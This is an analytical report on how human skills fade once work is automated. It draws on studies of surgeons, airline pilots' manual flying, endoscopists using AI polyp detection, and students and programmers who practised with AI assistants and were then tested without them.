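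Of the influences on how fast skills fade, occasional practice is the most useful to an employer because it can begin after the machine has taken over. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly when people had some chance to perform the task during the break, even if only in an earlier retest. The surgical review describes 46 US Navy medical corpsmen who learnt to open an emergency airway through the front of the neck and each returned once for a test. Of those tested after six months, 32% met the standard, compared with 14% of those tested after a year. Another group had a single refresher session before being tested at two years, and 60% of them met the standard. The groups were small, but the refresher seems to have more than made up for the extra year.

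Maintenance practice may preserve only part of a skill. Eleven surgical residents who had reached proficiency with a surgical robot kept practising on a simulator for eight weeks. They could still drive a needle as well as before, but they took over 20% longer to sew a running suture. In another study, 19 orthopaedic residents practised a knee repair monthly, once or not at all over several months, and even those who had no practice got no worse. They had each performed the repair 12 times over three weeks at the start, which may have been enough for them to retain the skill without further practice.

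Retraining may also make a skill last longer the next time. Surgical residents who had trained to proficiency in keyhole surgery were tested six to eight months later, and 86% needed retraining in the harder of two knot-tying tasks. At the next test, 11 to 14 months after the original training, 48% needed retraining in that task. Another round or two of training could make a skill much more durable, so a poor first result doesn't necessarily mean that the course failed.

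### A year without microsurgery

Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested medical students who had learnt to sew under magnification. The students had no surgical experience before the course of four weekly two-hour sessions. For the test, they closed a slit in a silicone tube six millimetres wide with 12 stitches. Of the 30 students, 25 came back a year later, and none of them had done more than an hour of microsurgical sewing since the course.

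The table gives the middle result in each test. The last two columns are calculated from the share of the gain that the students had kept, assuming exponential loss of skill for the first and linear loss for the second.

| Measure | End of course | One year later | Share of gain kept | Half-life if exponential | Half-life if a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 28.5 minutes | 34.1 minutes | 76% | 30 months | 25 months |
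| Errors | 42 | 56 | 68% | 22 months | 19 months |
| Quality of technique (4 to 12 points) | 9 | 7 | 60% | 16 months | 15 months |

The same people's skill at the same task therefore had three different half-lives, and the one for speed was nearly twice as long as the one for technique. A hospital that timed its returning surgeons would judge them more favorably than one that watched how they handled the needle. Most of the extra errors were dropped needles and threads.

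The students did much better than the averages in the meta-analysis suggest. On Tatel's lines, people would keep about 52% of their gain in speed and 20% of their gain in accuracy after a year. But there were only 25 students, so the confidence interval for the share of the error reduction they kept is wide, from 25% to 92%. If the decline was exponential, the half-life of the error reduction could be anything from six months to more than eight years.

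Some of the loss may not have been forgetting. The students sewed six practice stitches before the test at the end of the course, but none before the test a year later. Schildt and colleagues think a second attempt at the later test, made after a five-minute break, may measure the decay more accurately. On that attempt, the students were as fast as they had been at the end of the course. They still made a median of five more errors, though this could have been chance, and the quality of their technique was still a point lower.

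How the students were taught may also have mattered. Those who learnt only from videos and those taught by experienced surgeons performed about equally well at the end of the course, but over the year the video group slowed down by about nine minutes and the other group by about four. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and all five students who failed to return had learnt from videos. If larger studies find the same difference, an occupation that replaces its last teachers with recordings could produce graduates who pass the same test but lose the skill sooner.

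### How quickly people relearn

Someone who scores poorly on their first attempt may still benefit from their original training, because they may recover the skill with a little practice even when they can't produce it on demand. These relearning savings can survive after the score has fallen a long way. Schmidt and Bjork's distinction between what is accessible now and what a person has learnt helps explain why.

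The microsurgery students had needed an eight-hour course to reach their original speed. A year later, they regained it after one attempt lasting about 34 minutes, which is roughly 93% less practice time. This figure applies only to speed and includes any gain from warming up. Their technique would have needed more practice, but nobody measured how much.

The longest intervals without practice come from early researchers who experimented on themselves. Tatel describes how Swift taught himself to type over 50 days at the start of the twentieth century, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. Hill learnt to type over five months of daily practice and tested how quickly the skill came back after 25 years and again after 50, when Hill was over 80. Swift also taught two people to juggle and tested one of them six years later. In these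 studies, people usually began below their old standard but regained it in less time than they had taken to learn the task.

These experiments each had only one or two participants, too few to give an average, but they show that some benefit from training can last for decades. Studies of surgery offer similar evidence over shorter periods. In the review by de Andres Crespo and colleagues, ten first-year residents had clearly lost skill on a simulator from the fourth month onwards, but they needed significantly fewer sessions to regain it than to learn it initially.

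Whether a planner should use first-attempt performance or relearning savings depends on how much time people will have to prepare. A doctor who must open a blocked airway has minutes, so only the first attempt counts. If a hospital's scheduling software fails and the staff can cope for a week, the former schedulers' performance after two days of practice matters more. The second situation is more common in most office work, so half-lives based on first attempts would understate how useful lapsed staff are. Relearning also requires tools, practice material and often somebody to correct mistakes, so the savings are of little value where the equipment has been thrown away.

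### Experts after years away

Most of these studies tested beginners who had trained for hours or days and then stopped for weeks or months. There is very little evidence about people who practised for years and then stopped for years, as those who might take back an automated function would have done.

Studies that include experts often fail to test what happens when they stop practising. In one, nine trainees and ten senior consultants practised a keyhole operation on a simulator. The trainees kept their skill for six months but had returned to their pre-training level by 18 months. The consultants' performance stayed steady, but they were doing keyhole surgery every day. A better study tested 16 urologists, including trainees and experts, who stopped using a surgical robot for six weeks. Both groups became less accurate, and the trainees lost more accuracy than the experts. This supports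 the idea that long experience protects a skill, but the study covered only six weeks.

Experience in a job may not protect a recently learnt skill from fading. Six consultant orthopaedic surgeons practised an unfamiliar keyhole shoulder repair and improved over four sessions, but six months later they had lost the improvement. An occupation with many experienced workers could therefore still have too few people who can perform a particular task, if those workers learnt it late or rarely did it.

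Emergency doctors work continuously but seldom perform certain life-saving procedures, so they provide some evidence of how skills fade over longer periods. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 studies, most of them small and few of them on fully qualified doctors. One study covered 107 emergency doctors in France and French Guiana who had trained in resuscitating children. Their performance in a simulation was already declining six months after the training, and after four years the benefit had gone completely. These doctors had been treating patients throughout, so neither a headcount nor a rule about hours worked would have shown the loss.

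It is unclear how to apply a beginner's rate of decay to an expert. Suppose training raises a beginner's performance by 1.5 standard deviations, and an expert is 6 above the level of someone with no training. If both lose a fixed 0.08 standard deviations a month, the expert takes about three years to lose half of that advantage. If both lose a fixed proportion, with a half-life of 6.5 months, the expert loses half in 6.5 months. Planners who use the same published figure could therefore disagree by a factor of nearly six about how long expertise lasts. The expert also starts further above the required standard, so an expert who has lost half the advantage may still be good enough to do the work.

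Retired experts could lose skills faster because they are older. In the experiments that Dinerstein describes, older participants lost more skill over two weeks and were less aware of the loss. Those participants had only just learnt the tasks, so the result may not apply to a skill that someone used for 30 years. Still, a 70-year-old who stopped work five years ago may have kept less skill than a 40-year-old who stopped at the same time.

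Regulators and employers could collect better evidence without waiting decades, because many people have already stopped using these skills. They could pick former practitioners at random from old registers, in groups that left one, three, five and ten years ago, and give them the same task as current practitioners. With 100 people in each group, they could estimate each group's average to within about 0.2 standard deviations. They should record the first attempt separately, then test people again after a day or two of practice. The first score would show who could step in at once, and the second would begin to show how much retraining the others need.

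## Airline pilots: skill loss among people still in the job

Airline pilots can fall out of practice without leaving the job. They usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, a small part of total flight time, according to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022). A captain can therefore work for 20 years and get very little practice at flying without automation. Researchers have tested several groups of working pilots in simulators, so there is better evidence about this skill than about most others that have been automated.

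### What the automation does

Pilots can switch off some of an airliner's automatic systems while leaving others on. The table follows the description by Casner and colleagues.

| System | What it does | What pilots must do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Moves the flight controls | Move the controls by hand |
| Autothrottle | Sets the engine thrust | Adjust the thrust levers to control speed |
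| Flight director | Works out which control movements will keep the aircraft on its path and displays them | Read the instruments and work out the movements |
| Flight management computer | Tracks the aircraft's position along a route that the pilots have entered, and starts each new leg | Keep track of position, tune radio beacons and decide when to start each leg |
| Alerting system | Reports faults in the instruments and other equipment | Notice that a reading is wrong and find out why |

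Flying on "raw data" means turning off both the autopilot and the flight director and relying on basic readings such as heading, height and speed. During an approach in cloud, these readings include the aircraft's distance from two radio beams. The localizer beam marks the runway centreline, and the glide slope beam marks the correct angle of descent. Researchers who test raw-data flying vary in which other systems they switch off, so some tests are much harder than others.

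### Hand flying, navigation and fault-finding

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learnt these skills thoroughly, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

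People who have never flown also seem to retain control skills fairly well. In *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens (2019) taught 38 novices to keep a simulated aircraft steady and retested them over the next six months. Their skill appeared to fall quickly at first and then more slowly, and they regained it faster than they had first learnt it.

The 16 Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had never stopped flying, but they had spent 89% of their flying hours in aircraft with a flight director. During the simulated arrival, the researchers assigned them 48 speeds and 48 heights in total. With the autopilot on, the pilots strayed by more than 10 knots from four of the speeds and by more than 300 feet from one of the heights. On raw data (without the flight director), they missed seven speeds and five heights, a difference that could easily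 be chance. Two pilots on raw data drifted completely off the glide slope during the approach, but they quickly noticed and broke off the landing. The pilots had more trouble with the climb after an abandoned landing, missing 14 of 64 assigned speeds when they flew it by hand, with and without the flight director.

They did much worse when they navigated by radio beacon, without the flight management computer. Nearly all of the 16 pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three went below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Seven were at least two nautical miles out when they should have abandoned it. Four read a height aloud from the chart but then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

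The pilots usually noticed the instrument faults but often reacted badly. All 16 remarked that something was wrong when one altimeter began to lag, yet 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Five of those 12 had not checked the other altimeters. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight set it off at least four times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust.

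These results don't prove that navigation fades faster than hand flying, because the pilots had practised hand flying more. None of the 16 ever navigated by beacon to stay in practice, whereas airline pilots regularly take off and land by hand. The 1971 study is better evidence on this point because its pilots practised neither skill for four months. The 747 pilots' earlier scores are also unknown, so some may never have been good at diagnosing faults.

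Inattention during the test, rather than skill loss, could also explain some of the errors. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and this accounted for roughly 30% of the variation between pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had lost the skill because they had got out of the habit of following what the computer was doing.

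None of this gives a half-life for flying skill, and the one that can be derived from a recent paper rests on a misattributed figure. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) bases an exponential model partly on a 30% decline in cognitive flying skills over four months, which implies a half-life of nearly eight months. The paper attributes the 30% to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once and reported no such figure.

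### Recent practice and career hours

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. They flew a simulated approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. At the end of the approach, cloud hid the runway and they had to climb away. An examiner judged that 78% met the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22% were tolerable but noticeably weaker, although all 66 had just passed their annual licence check in the same simulator.

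The pilots' total flying experience ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours, but it did not correlate significantly with any measure of how well they flew. However, pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier airspeed, and the number of these approaches accounted for about 19% of the variation in steadiness after allowing for total hours. Ebbatson compared recent practice with 74 measures of performance. About four significant results would be expected by chance, but there were 12, all favouring the pilots with more practice.

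Good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, so their practice may be partly a result of their skill. This is less of a problem in *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), which compared pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice. The study tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. About half flew the Airbus A320 on short routes, and the rest flew the larger A340 on long ones. All of them flew an approach on raw data in a simulator.

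The next table gives each group's average from *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same flights.

| Group | Age | Total flying hours | Landings in the past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18 |
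| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24 |

Long-haul pilots followed the beams less accurately than short-haul pilots. Route length predicted accuracy better than anything else in the study, and Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice matters significantly more than total hours or time since flight school. The long-haul first officers had averaged about seven landings in 90 days, more than twice what the ordinary US rule requires for carrying passengers, so such a rule would not have identified them.

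The study's main weakness is that the two groups flew different aircraft. An A340 is more than four times as heavy as an A320, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the aircraft rather than the pilots. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same simulator, so the aircraft can't explain why those with more recent practice did better. The two studies have different weaknesses but similar results, so it is fairly likely that recent practice improves performance.

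A smaller study, *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), found no difference between the two kinds of flying. In it, 30 US airline pilots flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, with 4 as the standard for an airline pilot's licence. The average grade was below 4 for every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 for take-offs to less than 2.4 for holding patterns. Pilots rarely fly holding patterns on raw data, so this fits the idea that the skills declined from disuse. Yet all 30 had at least somewhat agreed that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data.

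Widebody pilots got similar grades to narrowbody pilots, who typically make far more landings. But Gillen's study included only 12 widebody and 18 narrowbody pilots. With groups that small, a difference would have to be about one standard deviation to be detected reliably, and a five-point scale would miss small errors that a flight recorder would register. The result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of recent practice.

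### Why two good studies seem to disagree

Casner and colleagues reported that pilots' hand-flying skills were "largely intact", while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that they were eroding. Differences in method explain most of the conflict.

| | Casner and colleagues | Haslbeck and Hoermann |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 16 volunteers, all flying the Boeing 747 | 126 chosen at random from two Airbus fleets |
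| Comparison | The same pilots with more and less automation | Pilots who landed often and pilots who rarely landed |
| Hand-flying task | An arrival, an approach and a missed approach | An approach in gusty wind and low cloud |
| Scoring | Counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet from the assigned height | Measured how far pilots were from the ideal path |

A pilot who wanders a little from the beam, but never far enough to be in danger, would do well on scoring that counts large errors and badly on scoring that measures precision. Casner and colleagues described some "rustiness" in their pilots' handling, but they had no comparison group of pilots who practised often. If all 16 pilots had become less precise over the years without making many large errors, the study would not have revealed it.

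Volunteers may also be better pilots than average. Haslbeck and his co-workers avoided this problem by having the airline schedule pilots for the test as part of their duties.

The studies give different figures for how often the loss is serious, but they tested so few pilots that the figures are compatible. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a major European airline. Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) strayed outside the limits for a licence test. Two of Casner's 16 pilots (13%), flying on raw data, drifted further off the glide slope than the licence limit allows. Most likely, pilots who seldom fly by hand become less accurate, and a minority of them become bad enough to fail a test.

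### What pilot numbers and flight hours leave out

The long-haul captains in that 2014 study averaged 15,020 flying hours and the short-haul first officers averaged 3,374, yet the captains' typical error was more than twice as large. Anyone who used total hours to choose pilots for a flight without automation would have chosen the wrong group. Flying hours mostly measure time in the cockpit, and on a long flight the automation does nearly all the flying.

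Headcount can be misleading in the same way. Suppose an airline has 1,000 short-haul pilots, 93% of whom can fly an approach on raw data within the licence limits. After expanding into long-haul flying, it has 200 short-haul pilots and 900 long-haul pilots, and only 74% of the long-haul pilots can fly within the limits. The airline now has 10% more pilots, but the number who can fly within the limits has fallen from about 930 to about 850. The percentages come from the 2014 study, which chose two very different groups, so a real airline would probably see a smaller effect.

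This example shows how unaided ability could fall while the occupation grows, but none of these studies shows that this ability has fallen among pilots as a whole. Researchers would have had to give the same test to comparable samples of pilots in different decades to show that. Ebbatson found that 77% of the 66 British pilots thought automation had made their hand flying worse, but people's impressions of their skills are poor evidence.

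Any count of proficient pilots also depends on which parts of the job they must be able to do. If an airline had lost only its autopilots, most of the 16 pilots Casner tested could probably have coped, but if it had also lost its flight management computers, only one could have navigated without a significant error, at least on the first attempt. The number of people who can do a whole job unaided can't be higher than the number who can do the part that the fewest can do, so planners should test that part first.

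The studies also affect when planners should start counting a skill half-life. A retired worker seems to stop using a skill on the last day at work. But a pilot who never navigates by beacon stopped using that skill when the computer took over the task, perhaps 20 years before retirement. A planner who counts from the retirement date would greatly overestimate how much of the pilot's skill is left.

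### What regulators and airlines have done

US and European regulators have mostly responded with advice. The FAA recommends that airlines allow and encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically for a whole departure and arrival, and potentially for an entire flight. It lets the captain decide when conditions are suitable. It also asks airlines to give long-haul pilots enough time at the controls, because long-haul crews make few landings and those with relief pilots share them among more people.

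In the same guidance, FAA notes that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that their test results may not reveal their underlying skill. It suggests adding unexpected exercises, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, autothrust or guidance from controllers. FAA's guidance is not legally binding, but US rules do require airlines to train pilots in some manual manoeuvres, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

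The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, when feasible, in normal flights. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which updates a 2013 bulletin, it also asks them to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers aboard. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect the automation whenever possible below a certain height. The agency decided the problem did not justify a binding safety directive.

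Airlines have been slow to let pilots practise. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of just over 20 airlines. About 30% admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. All the European airlines said they trained pilots in manual flying both in simulators and on normal flights. Some respondents said many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying on normal flights. Others said pilots avoid it because an imprecise approach might show up in flight-data monitoring, and that the least experienced pilots practise least. In October 2026, former Boeing instructor Mohan Ranganathan was still complaining of "too much reliance on automation" in The New Indian Express' *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* (2026).

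The evidence that more practice would help is mostly indirect. Pilots who have flown by hand recently tend to do it better, but this doesn't show that a policy of encouraging practice improves their skills. The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless the airline has "validated scientific evidence" for them, which suggests that the FAA knew of no well-supported figure.

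More hand flying might also do little to improve navigation and fault-finding, where pilots seem to need the most help. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but leaves the flight director and the flight management computer on practises moving the controls, the part of the skill that lasts best. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in airline training, but they handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. An airline could test a better programme by giving randomly chosen crews extra practice at flying on raw data and diagnosing unfamiliar faults, then comparing them with other crews a year later.

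### A tail strike at East Midlands

Practising on real flights also has risks. Ebbatson describes an accident at East Midlands airport in England that British investigators reported on in 2002. In fairly good weather, the crew of an Airbus A321 decided to fly the approach by hand. They turned off the autopilot and autothrust but kept the flight director on. Because they had not selected its approach mode, it did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft was slightly too high.

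The crew noticed the mistake, turned off the flight director and continued on raw data. They had enough distance left to correct the height, but the pilot could not hold a steady path and let the speed fall too far. The aircraft reached the runway with too little energy, so the pilot had to raise the nose unusually high to slow the descent. It landed heavily and its tail hit the runway, causing substantial damage.

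The investigators found that the aircraft had been fully serviceable before the accident. They concluded that the pilot's manual flying was inadequate and contributed significantly to the accident. Their judgement concerned one approach, and they could support it with evidence of how the aircraft had flown.

It is much harder to show that the pilot had *lost* the skill. The pilot might have flown well on raw data years earlier and then fallen out of practice, or might never have learnt to do it properly. A competent pilot could also have flown badly that day after being surprised to find the aircraft too high. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the pilot's results from an earlier, similar test and a record of how often the pilot had flown on raw data since. A licence check passed with the flight director on would not be enough.

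The accident also cannot show whether more manual flying would make airlines safer. The crew's first mistake was in setting up the automation, and they would probably have landed normally if they had left the autopilot on and selected the right mode. These facts fit both the argument that the pilot needed more manual practice and the argument that the airline should not have allowed such practice with passengers aboard.

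Larger collections of accidents have similar limits. Leonidov counted 73 cases in which airline crews lost control in flight between 2010 and 2024. The reports on 41 of them mentioned poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. These are different problems, and a pilot could have any of them without having lost a skill. Accident reports also leave out the crews who coped. At one airline in Gillen's study, instrument failures forced crews to fly on raw data twice in ten years, and both crews landed safely.

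## What the measures show where work is now delegated to AI

Researchers have had decades to study pilots, but doctors and programmers began delegating work to AI only a few years ago. The number of people who can do that work unaided could shrink because practitioners lose their skills, newcomers never develop them (never-skilling), or employers hire fewer people. Each possibility needs its own evidence, since a fall in hiring, for example, doesn't show whether the people already in the job are getting worse at it.

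### Polyp detection in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the same video and draw a box around anything suspicious. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

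Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off at random by date. The researchers compared unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

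| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by six percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex. Only four of the 19 doctors improved.

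The doctors had hardly stopped practising, so this may not be skill decay in the usual sense. In the second period they did 648 unassisted examinations, 18% fewer than in the first. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to spot an adenoma after a few weeks of slightly less practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy with AI assistance. The Boeing 747 pilots whose minds wandered also made more navigation errors. If the problem is attention, it could appear within weeks and disappear as quickly.

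### Other explanations for the Polish result

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed time to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the study has no record of how long they inspected the bowel.

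Budzyń and colleagues point out that more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and age mattered more than sex. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. The adjusted analysis used only these two age groups, so it could have missed differences within them.

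The figure for assisted examinations is also hard to explain by deskilling alone. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors' detection rate with the software in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the first. For deskilling to explain this, they would have to have become so inattentive that the software couldn't make up the difference. A change in patients or workload is a simpler explanation, since it would lower detection both with and without the software. The difference between the two rates could also be chance.

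Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, of 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points. Regression to the mean could explain why their rates fell furthest, but it explains the overall drop only if the four centres together had just had an unusually good three months.

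Detection probably fell, but the study can't show how much of this came from AI. It also doesn't give a half-life, because the doctors never stopped doing colonoscopies and nobody knows how well they would have performed before training.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication of the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori also worked on. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often each group found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

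| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got significantly worse. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss.

The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did the unassisted examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the software is gone. If so, experienced doctors at a hospital that had to manage without AI might recover their skills within months, without taking a course.

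Other evidence counts against this explanation. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study in which doctors' unassisted detection rates held up after AI arrived, although the doctors could have improved for unrelated reasons in that time. The Norwegian trial may also have missed some of the loss, because it didn't count polyps under five millimetres, and critics say the software mainly helps doctors find very small growths.

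*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that AI has already caused skill decay among doctors therefore comes from 19 people over six months, and the decline could have several other causes. A larger trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning the software to some doctors, then regularly testing all of them without it.

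### Learners who did worse without AI

To test for never-skilling, researchers let some learners practise with AI, take it away, and compare them with learners who never had it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial in mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version with instructions to protect learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than those with textbooks, and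 students with the modified one 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had it. The modified version largely avoided this harm.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both AI groups were far ahead. An employer who judges trainees by their finished work could make the same mistake.

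In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 people, most of them professional or freelance developers, to complete two coding tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz everyone then took without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the fellowship under which Shen did the work. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

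The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had to solve errors alone, and they ran into a median of three during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. People who take over from a machine after a fault need this skill most.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

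| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
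| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took only a few minutes longer than those who handed it everything. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the seven may have scored well because they were already better programmers.

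The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one set of tools, so it can't show whether a programmer who works this way for years becomes less capable overall. It also used GPT-4o, an old model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with coding agents, which leave the programmer with less to do.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 online participants in total. In each, some people solved practice problems with GPT-5 available and then lost it without warning for the last three problems. The others worked without AI throughout.

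| Trial | Last problems solved, AI group | Last problems solved, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The second trial gives a better estimate for fractions than the first. The first trial excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers, so more of them remained in that group. In the second trial, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the gap between the groups was six percentage points, down from 17 in the first.

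The AI groups also skipped more of the last problems, though in the second trial this difference could have been chance. Liu and colleagues think unaided work feels harder to people who have just had instant answers. The participants already knew some arithmetic and spent about 15 minutes on the task, so they almost certainly hadn't forgotten how to add fractions. The AI groups had also missed the warm-up that participants without AI got from solving the earlier problems. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and nobody retested the participants the next day. The trials are therefore better evidence that people put in less effort just after losing AI than that they fail to acquire a skill.

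In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and they solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the group without AI. But those who had the AI and said they never used it solved 89%. An unused chatbot is unlikely to improve anyone's arithmetic, so the more able or more determined people probably chose to do without it. Differences in ability or determination must also partly explain the low score of those who asked for answers.

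A smaller puzzle experiment is similarly hard to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked for it did worse at the end. Their worse performance fits the idea that AI replaces the reasoning people learn from, but it could also reflect that people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help.

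### Learners who kept what they had learnt

Other learners who trained with AI have done as well without it as those who never had it. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners learnt to program either with Codex, an early AI code generator, or without it. During training, the Codex group's programs were 1.8 times as likely to be correct, and the group finished in 57% of the time the other group took. The Codex group did as well as the other group when changing existing code by hand, and in a test without AI at the end of training. A week later it scored slightly higher, though this could have been chance.

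This trial is especially useful because it includes a delayed test, which the Trio and fractions experiments lack. The Codex group alternated between writing new code with AI and modifying code by hand, and this regular unaided practice may be why they kept up. But one week is short, and Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework had lasting losses.

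The less experienced Norwegian doctors are the closest example from a real workplace. They used AI while they were still fairly new to colonoscopy, and afterwards they found polyps at least as often as before. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the rate was almost the same in both periods, but they did not adjust this result for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase. The doctors' last examinations took place on average 17 months after their first, so one might have expected them to improve. However, research that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies, in which case little further improvement was likely. The trial had no group of new doctors who worked without AI throughout, so it can't show whether these doctors would have learnt more without it. Three of the seven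 did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

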